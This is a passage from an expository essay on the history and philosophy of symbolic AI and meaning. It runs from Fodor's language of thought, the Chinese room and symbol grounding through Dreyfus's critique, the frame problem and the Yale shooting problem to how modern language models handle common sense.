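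This matters because of an objection based on the speed of neurons. A neuron takes about ten milliseconds to fire, and people can recognize a word in less than a second, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in a row. Computer programs for such tasks typically needed many thousands. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that this rules out only the absurd idea that the brain carries out its operations as an electronic computer does, and that Classical operations can run in parallel. The objection also has fairly little force against Newell and Simon's experiments, since someone who spends ten minutes on DONALD + GERALD has time for many steps. But serial search looks much less promising as an account of how people recognize a word.

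The two sides also differ about rules. MYCIN stores its rules as lists, which it can read and print. Fodor and Pylyshyn require a Classical machine to have explicit data, but they let its builders wire in the entire program. For example, a Classical system that understands English must represent the structure of each sentence it processes, but it does not need to contain a written grammar.

Newell and Simon's definition of a physical symbol system is stricter than Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition of a Classical system. One of its five conditions is that every process the machine can carry out has an expression that designates it. Another is that the machine can create any expression and change it in any way. The machine that writes A when it finds A&B is Classical but fails both conditions, because it has no expression for its own rule and can only write down parts of what is already on the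 tape. Fodor and Pylyshyn borrow the term "physical symbol system" for brains and Classical computers, but a brain could fit their definition without fitting Newell and Simon's. If all our rules of reasoning were wired in, with no inner expressions that designate them, Fodor could still be right about Mentalese, but the necessity half of Newell and Simon's hypothesis would be false.

### Is GIVE made of anything?

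Schank's programs broke the meanings of verbs down into about a dozen primitive acts. One of these, ATRANS, stands for the transfer of something abstract, such as possession. "John gave Mary a book" and "Mary took a book from John" both become structures containing ATRANS, with John as the giver in the first and Mary as the taker in the second. The program then needs only the rule that the recipient has the thing after an ATRANS to infer from either sentence that Mary has the book. The same rule works for selling, stealing and inheriting.

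Fodor came to think that most word-sized concepts have no parts. On that view, GIVE, TAKE and STEAL are separate atoms, and a thinker needs some other way to connect each of them to HAVE. This takes more rules and, as the argument about carburetors showed, seems to require an enormous innate stock of concepts. But it removes the need to say, using a dozen primitives, exactly how giving differs from handing over, donating or bequeathing. Fodor himself had endorsed the analysis of concepts into features in 1963, with Katz, as Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge in a footnote.

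Schank and Fodor disagreed about the vocabulary of thought, but their disagreement doesn't affect whether thought has a grammar, so a mind could be Classical on either view. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that a word's definition is not part of the word. The phrase "is an unmarried man" doesn't occur inside "is a bachelor", even if it is the definition, whereas the word "Mary" does occur inside "John loves Mary". So a language could have CUP and HAS-A-HANDLE as separate atoms, with a rule leading from one to the other, and still build sentences out of both.

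### Influence and common descent

Newell and Simon didn't get their hypothesis from Fodor. They write that the idea of a physical symbol system had essentially taken its present form by the mid-1950s, about twenty years before *The Language of Thought*. They trace it to the formal logic of Frege, Whitehead and Russell, and to Turing, Post and Church, who independently worked out what a machine or formal system can compute.

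Fodor's ideas share some sources with symbolic AI. Logicians had found that rules based only on the form of expressions could preserve relations of meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* cites David Hilbert's work on geometry and Whitehead and Russell's on arithmetic as examples. Turing's work showed that a machine could follow such rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe Classical cognitive science as a long attempt to apply the methods of proof theory, the branch of logic that studies formal proofs, to thought. That description would also fit the Logic Theorist.

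Fodor's more immediate influences came from philosophy and linguistics. Hilary Putnam proposed the computational theory of mind in 1961, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and doc.surf's online biography *Jerry Fodor* reports that Putnam had supervised Fodor's doctorate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the argument from productivity to Noam Chomsky. Chomsky had inferred that language is compositional because people can produce and understand endlessly many sentences, and Fodor applied the same reasoning to thought. From 1959 to 1986, Fodor taught at MIT, where Minsky also worked and Winograd wrote SHRDLU. He could easily have learned about AI there, but that doesn't show that he took the idea of Mentalese from it.

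A less direct influence is more likely. Fodor's main argument began with the best psychological theories of the day, including theories of concept learning. Newell and Simon said in 1975 that models based on symbol manipulation dominated the study of problem solving, long-term memory and "concept attainment", and that AI had developed in close collaboration with this kind of psychology. If psychologists had already borrowed the idea of computing over symbols from AI, it isn't surprising that Fodor found it in their theories. In that case, the success of those theories isn't independent evidence for both the physical symbol system and the language of thought.

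By the end of the decade the two sides were reading each other. In 1978 Fodor published an attack on procedural semantics, a theory of meaning from AI. Smith's 1982 bibliography includes that paper and *The Language of Thought*, as well as work by Minsky, Winograd, and Newell and Simon. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite three works by Newell, and also a book on Soar's methods that he wrote with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom. They cite nothing by Winograd or Schank, although SHRDLU and the restaurant script are among the best-known examples of the architecture they were defending.

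## Where the symbols get their meaning

If formal operations ignore what expressions mean, Fodor, like any programmer, has to explain why the expressions mean anything. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes Fodor's "formality condition", under which mental processes "have access only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of mental representations.

### Renaming the symbols

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, raised a version of this problem in a funny 1976 paper called *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He complained that programmers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, and took the names as evidence of what the programs did. Mitchell (2021) recounts in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics". He advised a programmer to call the main loop G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND, and see if anyone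 still believed that it "implements some part of understanding". According to C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver*, he also thought that GPS should have been called "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher". Paine (2009), in a blog post also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, adds that McDermott admitted to making the same mistakes.

Here is the small semantic network about whales with its labels replaced:

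```
G1  --R1-->  G2
G2  --R1-->  G3
G2  --R2-->  G4
G3  --R2-->  G5
G3  --R3-->  G6
```

After its names are replaced with labels such as G1, the program works exactly as before. A query for the R3 of G1 returns G6, where the same query used to return the result that Moby Dick breathes air.

But the network could just as well be about an office. Let G1 be Anna, G2 the sales team and G3 the London office, and let R1 mean "belongs to". R2 gives the hour people start work, 8 for the sales team and 9 for the rest of the office. R3 gives the day the office closes, which is Sunday. The program now correctly finds that Anna starts at 8 and has Sundays off. Nothing in the program or the network itself makes the network about whales rather than Anna.

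Some programmers knew this. Shapiro, describing a semantic network system, wrote that the labels "are meaningless symbols" which may be chosen to remind people of the concepts they represent.

McDermott's test shows that a program's labels are a bad reason for thinking that it understands, so its programmer has to find a better one. The test doesn't prove that the program understands nothing, since people understand things and their neurons don't have labels either.

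### Meanings as procedures

Procedural semantics, one proposed account of where symbols get their meaning, holds that the meaning of a word or sentence is a procedure. In SHRDLU, the meaning of "a red block which supports a pyramid" is a short program that can find such a block. William Woods built a system that answered geologists' questions about moon rocks by turning each question into a procedure for searching a database. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to people. He compared understanding a sentence to compiling a program, which the listener can then choose whether to run.

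Procedures seem to give symbols a use as well as a name. A program with a procedure for finding red blocks can do something with the word "red". But SHRDLU's procedure only looks for expressions like (COLOR-OF B1 RED), so it leads from one symbol to another.

Fodor attacked the theory in 1978 in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother". *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (Dennett, 1991) describes that paper as aimed at "AI in general and procedural semantics in particular". Fodor's argument is roughly a dilemma. Suppose first that the procedures deal only with what is inside the computer. Then turning an English sentence into a procedure is a kind of translation, which doesn't say what the sentence means. If you translate "whales are mammals" into Latin for someone who knows no Latin, they are no better off. The computer's machine-language instructions are, if anything, about the computer,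 such as which number to move to which place in memory, and not about whales.

If the procedures reach outside the computer, the meaning of "whale" could be a method of telling whether something is a whale. Fodor regarded this as a return to verificationism, the view that the meaning of a statement is the way to check it. Verificationism has well-known problems. A biologist who starts to identify whales by their DNA has a new procedure, but "whale" still means what it did before. We also understand the sentence "it rained here exactly ten million years ago", although nobody knows how to check it.

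Johnson-Laird replied the same year, in "What's wrong with grandma's guide to procedural semantics", that the theory need not be verificationist. On this theory, understanding a sentence is like compiling a program, and checking whether the sentence is true is like running it. You can compile a program that searches every planet in the universe for whales even if nobody could ever run it, so understanding a sentence doesn't require being able to check it. Fodor answered briefly in "In reply to Philip Johnson-Laird" (1979).

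However, the distinction doesn't help with the other half of the dilemma, because a program for finding whales contains a term for whales, and that term also needs a meaning.

Fodor's own theory has the same gap. He held that learning English involves learning to translate it into Mentalese, but translating "whale" as WHALE explains what "whale" means only if WHALE already means something.

### The Chinese room

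In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands and that the program explains how people understand. His main target was Schank's script programs, but he thought the argument applied equally to SHRDLU or any other program.

In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, Schank's programs could answer that he didn't, as people would.

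Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing. He also has rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and handing some of them back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The argument then runs as follows:

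1. A program consists of operations on symbols that it identifies only by their form.
2. Searle could carry out any such program by hand, including one that answers questions in Chinese perfectly.
3. He still wouldn't understand Chinese.
4. A computer running the program has nothing relevant to understanding that Searle lacks.
5. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

The second premise is true only in principle, since a person might need centuries to work out one answer by hand. But most of the dispute is about whether any understanding would have to be Searle's.

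The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that he is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand any Chinese.

McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) gives the obvious response to the Chinese room, which is that the process might understand Chinese even though everyone agrees that the person carrying it out doesn't. McCarthy calls the person Mr. Hyde and the process Dr. Jekyll.

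Searle's answer leaves this open, because something that goes on inside a person need not be available to that person. Similarly, a computer can simulate a second computer that contains a file no program on the first can open.

Searle also argues, more convincingly, that the only reason to credit the system with understanding is that it gives the right replies, and whether right replies are enough is the point in dispute. The part of him that handles English knows that the stories are about hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". So the systems reply exposes a gap in Searle's argument, but it doesn't show that the system understands. McCarthy himself said that Jekyll would understand only if "certain other conditions" were met.

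According to the robot reply, from Yale, one of those conditions might be that the symbols have causes and effects in the world, as they would if the computer were inside a robot with a camera and arms. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply has already conceded that symbol manipulation isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

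In his commentary, published with Searle's article, Fodor accepted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs and desires, but he found Searle's treatment of the robot unconvincing. He argued that the robot's symbols might well have meaning if the right kind of causes connected them to the world. In his view, Searle had shown only that a connection through a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind.

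Fodor could agree without giving up the language of thought, because the hypothesis requires only that thinking consists of formal operations on symbols that have meaning. The meaning can come from something other than those operations. Searle considered it incredible that understanding English is more of the same symbol manipulation, but he acknowledged that he had not disproved it.

Searle and Fodor still disagreed about what meaning is. Searle held that symbols have to mean something to whoever is using them, and that this depends on the causal powers of brains, or of something equivalent, though he didn't say which powers. Fodor held that a symbol can be about cows because of how it is connected to cows, whether or not anyone inside the system knows about the connection. He still had to explain which connections give a symbol its meaning.

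### The Chinese dictionary

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He compared it to trying to learn Chinese, without knowing any other language, from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more symbols you didn't understand. Harnad called this a merry-go-round, and argued that a program with access only to symbols can never get off it and reach their meanings.

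*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes Harnad's problem from Searle's argument. Searle asked whether a machine understands, while Harnad asked how its symbols could have a meaning that doesn't depend on human interpreters. Searle also meant his argument to cover neural networks. He imagined a man turning valves in a system of water pipes arranged like the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain, and denied that the man or the pipes understood Chinese. Harnad's problem was only about symbolic AI, and he thought it had a solution.

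His solution was to connect only the basic symbols directly to perception and build the others from them. A neural network could learn to pick out horses and stripes in the input from a camera or an eye. The system could then define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and recognize a zebra the first time it saw one.

Conceptual role semantics does without any such connection and holds that a symbol's meaning is its role in relation to all the other symbols. *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work* (Rey, 2018) lists the rejection of this view among Fodor's main positions. One problem is that if every connection counts, two people who disagree about whales don't have quite the same concept of a whale, and it becomes hard to say what they disagree about. Another is that relations between symbols don't settle what the symbols refer to. Adding facts about plankton and harpoons to the network would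 rule out the office, but you could still number every item, treat the links as relations between numbers, and read the whole network as arithmetic.

### A horse on a dark night

Fodor tried to explain the meaning of mental symbols by what causes them. In the simplest version of this idea, the symbol COW means cow because cows cause people to produce it. In his 1994 book, which Brook and Stainton (1997) discuss in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, he tried to reconcile the computational theory of mind with the view that content consists only of causal or lawlike relations between brain states and the world.

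But things other than cows can also cause the symbol COW. On a dark night you might see a horse in a field and think "cow". If COW means whatever causes it, then it means "cow or horse on a dark night", and your thought was true. The simple theory therefore makes it impossible to be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem because the theory gives COW a meaning with an "or" in it.

Fodor's answer, which he worked out in the late 1980s, was that horses on dark nights cause COW only because cows do, while cows would cause it even if horses didn't. If you came to use the symbol COW for trains instead, neither cows nor horses that look like cows would trigger it. But if you bought a good torch, horses would stop triggering COW and cows would still trigger it. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and held that a symbol means the thing whose connection to it the other connections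 depend on.

The appeal to laws helps with symbols for things that don't exist. No unicorn has ever caused anyone to think UNICORN, but it could still be true that unicorns would do so if there were any.

The look of a cow is a harder case. Cows usually cause COW by looking a certain way, so perhaps its connection with cows depends on its connection with that look, and COW means the look. Fodor could reply that no particular look is essential. A moo, a smell or a farmer's remark can also make you think of cows, and if one of these stopped working, the others would still connect you to cows.

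Critics have also asked why the dependence holds. The natural explanation is that you apply COW to the horse because you take it for a cow, but this assumes that COW already means cow. Fodor said the dependence only has to exist, and that he could describe it without mentioning meaning. That would make the theory non-circular, but it leaves the dependence itself, a rather important fact, unexplained.

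The theory gives mixed results when applied to the programs of the 1970s. SHRDLU's symbol BLOCK has no connection with real blocks, since the program's blocks exist only in a simulation. MYCIN's case is less clear. A doctor sees rod-shaped bacteria under a microscope and types that the organism is a rod, so real rods do cause the symbol ROD to appear in MYCIN's memory. But the connection depends on the doctor, who already knows what the word means.

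### Language models

Today's language models raise this question on a much larger scale, because they learn mostly from human-written text. They work with vectors (long lists of numbers) rather than the symbols of classical AI, so Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version the vector grounding problem.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) argues that the internal states of language models can refer to things in the world. To refer to a thing, a state must carry information about it and must have been selected, by evolution, learning or training, because it carries that information. The second condition offers an alternative to Fodor's explanation of error. A state whose function is to indicate cows is in error when a horse triggers it, just as a heart malfunctions when it fails to pump.

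In a summary for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a model trained on text could meet both conditions. People write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it. The model gets this information indirectly, but most of us also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly. Developers then train chatbots further to give accurate answers, which selects for internal states that help the model get the facts right. Models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game also develop states that track the position on the board. Adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting the conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that any of this amounts to understanding.

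Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) take the opposite view in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. People have already connected words to the world by seeing, touching and arguing about things, and the models exploit the patterns this leaves in text. On this view, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" rather than the fact itself. If one of its states tracks something in the world, it does so only through connections that people made. Floridi and colleagues extend this to models that process images, because a digital image is also a representation, not an experience of the world.

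This last step would apply equally to people unless Floridi and colleagues can explain what is special about experience, since the brain also receives only signals from the eyes and ears, not cows themselves. Their case is stronger against models trained on text alone, whose words connect to cows only through people who knew what the words meant, as with the symbols in MYCIN. But a person who has learned about quarks entirely from books can still be wrong about quarks, and not merely about what the books say. Floridi and colleagues would answer that such a person, unlike a language model, has other experience to build on.

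The selection condition has its own problem, which Fodor had raised against earlier theories of this kind. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, including flies. In a pond where nearly all such things are flies, evolution would favour the same frogs whether their internal signal meant "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Similarly, if human raters reward a chatbot for answers that seem accurate to them, training may select states that carry information about what raters will accept, which differs from the facts when the raters are wrong. Training that checks answers against the facts, for example by running code to see whether it works, gives better reason to think that the states are about the facts.

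## Common sense and the frame problem

Even if a program's symbols mean something, the program still needs the ordinary knowledge that everybody has, and a way to find the small part of it that matters at a given moment. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write this knowledge down as symbols. Fodor believed that people think in symbols, but he doubted that formal operations could find the relevant knowledge.

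### Dreyfus's four assumptions

AI researchers in the 1960s stayed optimistic even though their programs tended to do well at first and then stall. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced their optimism to four assumptions:

1. Biological: the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches.
2. Psychological: the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
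3. Epistemological: rules can describe all intelligent behaviour, and a computer can use them to reproduce it, whether or not people follow them.
4. Ontological: everything that matters for intelligent behaviour consists of separate facts, which stay the same from one situation to another.

The biological assumption seemed plausible because neurons fire in all-or-nothing pulses, a little like ones and zeros. Dreyfus replied that the brain would be digital only if each pulse counted as a separate step in processing information. If the number of pulses per second carries the information instead, the brain uses a continuous quantity, as a slide rule does. This was a good objection, but symbolic AI didn't need the assumption. Newell and Simon had said explicitly that they weren't assuming brains and computers had similar hardware.

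Dreyfus accused Newell and Simon of circular reasoning about the psychological assumption. Their program matched the transcript of one person solving problems, with five exceptions. He thought they could treat the exceptions as minor only if they already knew that the mind works like a program, but the programs were their evidence for that.

Dreyfus also attacked an early paper by Fodor on how people judge distance. The texture of a gravel path looks finer further away, and Fodor had concluded that the nervous system computes the texture's rate of change in a sequence of elementary operations. Dreyfus pointed out that equations can describe what a system does without the system solving them, as they do for the orbits of the planets. This is a good reply to the claim that the brain must be computing, but Dreyfus accepted the computer model as a hypothesis to test, which is roughly how Fodor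 presented it three years later.

The epistemological assumption could hold even if people don't follow the rules that describe their behavior. A cyclist stays upright by steering along a series of curves, whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't consult this rule, but an engineer might use it to build a robot that rides a bicycle. Dreyfus doubted that such rules exist for using language. "The idea is in the pen" sounds odd, but people talking about promising authors would understand it. A programmer could add a rule for this use of "in", but a speaker could break that rule too and still make sense.

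Dreyfus also used the regress of rules from Fodor's reply to Dennett. A program that needs a further rule to recognize when each rule applies never gets started. Dreyfus agreed that a computer could stop the regress by responding directly to its most basic inputs, but only if those inputs had the same significance in every situation. That condition depends on the ontological assumption.

### The box in the pen

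Minsky guessed that a machine would need about a hundred thousand facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations, and that a million might be enough for a very great intelligence. He added that anyone who disagreed could multiply the figures by ten.

Dreyfus took his main example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation. In it, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows at once that this is a playpen. Bar-Hillel thought no program could work this out, because people know too many facts to encode. Minsky proposed giving the program some simple physics, from which it could infer that a toy box doesn't fit inside a fountain pen.

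But if someone whispers the same sentence in a James Bond film, the pen may well be a fountain pen and the box a tiny device. The sizes of things show which meaning is intended only once you know the kind of situation. To recognize the situation, a program would have to look at features such as what people are wearing, how many are present or what the weather is like. Which features matter depends on some wider situation, which the program also has to recognize.

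Dreyfus concluded that a program needs either an endless series of wider contexts or a final one that requires no interpretation. People have something like a final context because they have bodies, needs and a shared culture. They also carry over a sense of what matters from one moment to the next, so they never have to work out their situation from scratch. He thought nobody could turn all this into a list of facts.

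John McCarthy had represented being at home as a fact about where a person is. Hubert Dreyfus pointed out that you can be at home while standing in the backyard, and that you can be inside a house you own without being at home if you haven't moved in yet. A programmer can handle each of these cases once somebody mentions it, but there always seem to be more.

### Papert's reply and Dreyfus's record

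The MIT researcher Seymour Papert had already written a furious answer to Dreyfus's earlier papers, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He complained that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think there wasn't one. For example, Dreyfus wrote as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking every item in turn. But a program can find a name in an alphabetical list of a million in about twenty checks, by looking in the middle, discarding the wrong half and repeating.

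Papert also rejected arguments based on how thinking feels. The blue sky looks smooth even though the retina that detects it is a mosaic of separate receptors. He asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed where the small machines of the 1950s had failed, a possibility Dreyfus had not considered. Papert took some pleasure in reporting that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

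These are strong objections to the claim that a computer could never do something. They are weaker against the claim that researchers would not get there by writing down facts and rules, and on that point Dreyfus did rather well. His book sorts intelligent activities into four areas, with a forecast for each:

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word translation | Programmable | Right |
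| Simple formal | Tic-tac-toe, routine logical proofs | Programmable | Right |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, harder proofs | Some progress, then trouble | Wrong: computers beat the best players at chess and go, and AI proves new theorems |
| Nonformal | Translation in context, riddles, recognizing distorted patterns | Impossible with rules applied to separate facts | Right about hand-written rules, wrong about digital computers |

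He also predicted that a chess player who could ask a machine to work through the alternatives would be a formidable opponent. This remained true for some years after computers could beat world champions.

The last row of the table needs qualifying because Dreyfus allowed two possible exceptions. He noted that a digital computer can simulate a network of neurons, but said that such a simulation would not be a heuristic program. He also left open whether a computer could start out like a child and learn, though he expected that a machine able to use natural language would need a body.

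### Two thousand things that don't change

In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove in logic that a simple plan would work, in which someone looks up a friend's number in a telephone book and then dials it. The proof failed because the axioms did not rule out that looking up the number had made the telephone disappear. They had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

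A program that reasons about actions in logic needs statements of what each action leaves unchanged. These statements are called frame axioms, and a program soon needs a great many of them. McCarthy and Hayes called this the frame problem. With 20 actions and 100 facts that could change, there are 2,000 pairs of an action and a fact. If each action changes three facts, 60 statements describe the changes and 1,940 describe what stays the same. With 1,000 actions and 10,000 facts, there are ten million pairs.

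Because STRIPS leaves unchanged every fact that an operator doesn't mention, its programmer writes down only the 60 changes. This works if the lists are complete and nothing happens except the robot's own actions. Suppose the robot pushes BOX2 from c to b with a parcel on top. The operator for pushing mentions only the robot and the box, so if the program has stored the parcel's position as c, the stored position will still be c after the push. The programmer can fix this by storing the fact that the parcel is on BOX2 and having the program work out the parcel's position from the box's, but must anticipate that a box might have a parcel on it.

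Logicians wanted to state the assumption behind STRIPS in a form a program could reason with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* calls this assumption the common sense law of inertia, which says that an action doesn't change a fact unless there is evidence that it does. Ordinary logic can't express this law because the law has an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving a chair doesn't normally change its colour, but moving it into a vat of paint does. Logicians therefore turned to nonmonotonic logics, as they did for inheritance with exceptions.

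### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, both at Yale, found that the obvious way of doing this gives the wrong answer. The example in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) has three events. Somebody loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person with it. Call the starting situation S0 and the situations after each event S1, S2 and S3. There are four axioms:

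1. The person is alive in S0.
2. After loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when somebody shoots, the person is dead afterwards. The shooting is then "abnormal" with respect to the person's being alive.
4. A fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the event is abnormal with respect to that fact.

McCarthy had proposed a method called circumscription, which in this case means assuming no more abnormality than the axioms require. That should leave only the death. But two stories fit the axioms equally well:

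| | Intended story | Rival story |
|---|---|---|
| S1, after loading | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | Dead | Alive |
| The one abnormality | Shooting ends the person's life | Waiting unloads the gun |

In the rival story, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait for no reason. This adds one abnormality but avoids another, because shooting with an unloaded gun doesn't kill anyone. Both stories are minimal, because neither story's abnormality can be removed. In this logic a conclusion follows only if it is true in every minimal story, so it doesn't follow that the person is dead.

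Sometimes a tie like this is reasonable. If Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't, you can't tell whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. Hanks and McDermott accept that neither conclusion should follow in that case, but nobody who hears about the shooting thinks it might be a tie.

People seem to follow the story from beginning to end and accept something abnormal only when they have to. Some logicians therefore proposed choosing the version in which abnormalities come as late as possible. This rules out the version in which the gun unloads during the wait. But suppose you park your car on Monday and find on Wednesday that it is gone. The same rule implies that the car disappeared just before you returned, although it could have disappeared at any time since Monday.

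Raymond Reiter found a better solution in 1991. For each fact, the programmer writes one axiom that covers everything that can make it true or false:

- The gun is loaded after an event if and only if the event is loading, or the gun was loaded before and the event is not unloading.
- The person is alive after an event if and only if they were alive before and the event is not a shot from a loaded gun.

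The gun is loaded in S1 because somebody has just loaded it. It is still loaded in S2 because waiting doesn't unload it, so the shot kills the person. This is ordinary logic, and the program with 100 facts needs 100 such axioms instead of almost 2,000 frame axioms. In the 1990s, Murray Shanahan kept the default reasoning but split it into two steps. The program first assumes that actions have no effects except the listed ones, and only then applies the law of inertia. Waiting has no listed effects, so it can't unload the gun.

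The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. The solutions, like STRIPS, still require somebody to list the relevant causes. For example, if a child playing with a gun can also unload it, Reiter's first axiom is false until somebody adds that cause.

### When to stop thinking

Philosophers used "frame problem" for something much broader. McCarthy's notes *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) still define it narrowly, as the problem of how to avoid stating everything that stays the same. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) describes the objections that philosophers put under this name as "merely superficially related". But the philosophers' problem is serious, whatever it is called.

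A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea has to update its beliefs about where the cup is and about the spoon that was in it. It doesn't have to reconsider the date or the colour of the teapot. The problem is how the robot can know which beliefs to check without going through all of them. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that some parts of the mind avoid the frame problem because they use only a limited range of information. In a well-known illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you measure them, so the visual system apparently can't use what you know. General reasoning has no such limits. News of a bad coffee harvest in Brazil may affect whether your brother visits at Christmas, if he trades coffee. Fodor compared this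 to science, where evidence for a theory can come from anywhere.

Formal operations have trouble capturing how a thought affects your plans. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor gives the example of the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. This complicates your plans if you meant to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to drive. The thought has the same structure in both cases, so an operation that uses only that structure can't determine how much difference it makes. The operation would also have to use the rest of your plans, and perhaps the rest of your beliefs.

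A computer could do this in principle, but it would take far too long. Minsky's million facts form about 500 billion pairs. A program that checked a million pairs per second for a connection would need almost six days, and the coffee example involves more than two facts.

Fodor therefore doubted that AI, or any computational psychology of the time, could explain general reasoning. Of the five claims in his language of thought hypothesis, he still held that thoughts are compositional mental sentences with logical structure, but he doubted that formal computation over those sentences accounts for all thinking. So he agreed with Dreyfus about much of what symbolic AI would fail to do, while rejecting almost everything Dreyfus believed about the mind.

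Fodor also objected to the law of inertia itself. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is switched on. Switching the refrigerator off then changes a fact about every particle in the universe, so it isn't obvious that most actions leave most things unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a program can represent this change in a single short statement, so it causes no technical trouble. The puzzle is why we are right to leave fridgeons out of our vocabulary, and it arises for anyone who generalizes from experience, not just for AI.

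The best reply to Hamlet's problem is that people don't fully solve it either. A novice chess player knows all the rules and still misses their consequences, and people forget ordinary things like the spoon. A mind only needs to find what is relevant often enough to get by, and it can use rules of thumb for this. Fodor objected that choosing which rules of thumb to use also depends on what is relevant. But a mind doesn't have to make that choice afresh each time, because evolution and experience could have shaped its habits of attention. The comparison with science also makes the task look harder than it is. A scientific community can take decades to notice that two facts are connected, while most everyday conclusions draw on a few readily available facts.

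This reply shows how a computational mind could cope, but it doesn't tell an engineer how to build one.

### Cyc

In 1984 Douglas Lenat took up Minsky's challenge almost literally by starting Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a language based on logic. His team recorded, for example, that nobody can be in two places at once and that dead people stay dead. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of such statements, far more than even Minsky's enlarged estimate.

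Cyc's designers knew that facts depend on context. They divided its statements into "microtheories", so that vampires could exist in one about Dracula and not in one about biology. Microtheories can settle what "pen" means in "the box is in the pen" if the program already knows whether it is in a nursery or a spy film. But the program still has to choose the right microtheory, which is the problem Dreyfus had described.

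In an early test, Cyc processed a story about a man named Fred who was shaving with an electric razor. Its knowledge base included the fact that people have no electrical parts. Because it treated the razor as part of Fred while he was shaving, it generated a question about whether he was still a person. People could correct such errors one at a time. Cyc found some commercial uses, but Gryz, in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, judges its results unimpressive for the resources it used. One project can't prove that a better-designed one would fail, but Cyc's developers had almost forty years to improve it.

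### What language models do with the box

Language models succeeded at this in a different way. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that asks what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The answer changes if "big" becomes "small". He named these questions Winograd schemas, after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. By 2019 neural networks answered about 90% of the original set correctly. Current models easily explain what is in the pen, whether in the nursery or in the Bond film, and they also understand "The idea is in the pen."

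Running a business is a harder test, because nobody marks the relevant facts in advance. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests and chatted sensibly with customers, but it lost money. It kept charging $3 for a drink even after a customer pointed out that employees could take the same drink free from a refrigerator next to the shop. With newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped losing money later that year, and the models of 2026 are stronger still.

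Dreyfus was right that lists of facts and rules would not produce this ability. But language models count against his more general argument that a machine which starts from fixed, context-free inputs can never reach meanings that depend on the situation. A language model starts from such inputs, since the word "pen" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time. The network then adjusts those numbers according to the surrounding words, without a body or any experience of playpens. A defender of Dreyfus can say that the model gets its sense of what matters from the people who wrote its training text. That is probably true, but he had argued that a digital computer couldn't have such a sense at all, whatever its source.

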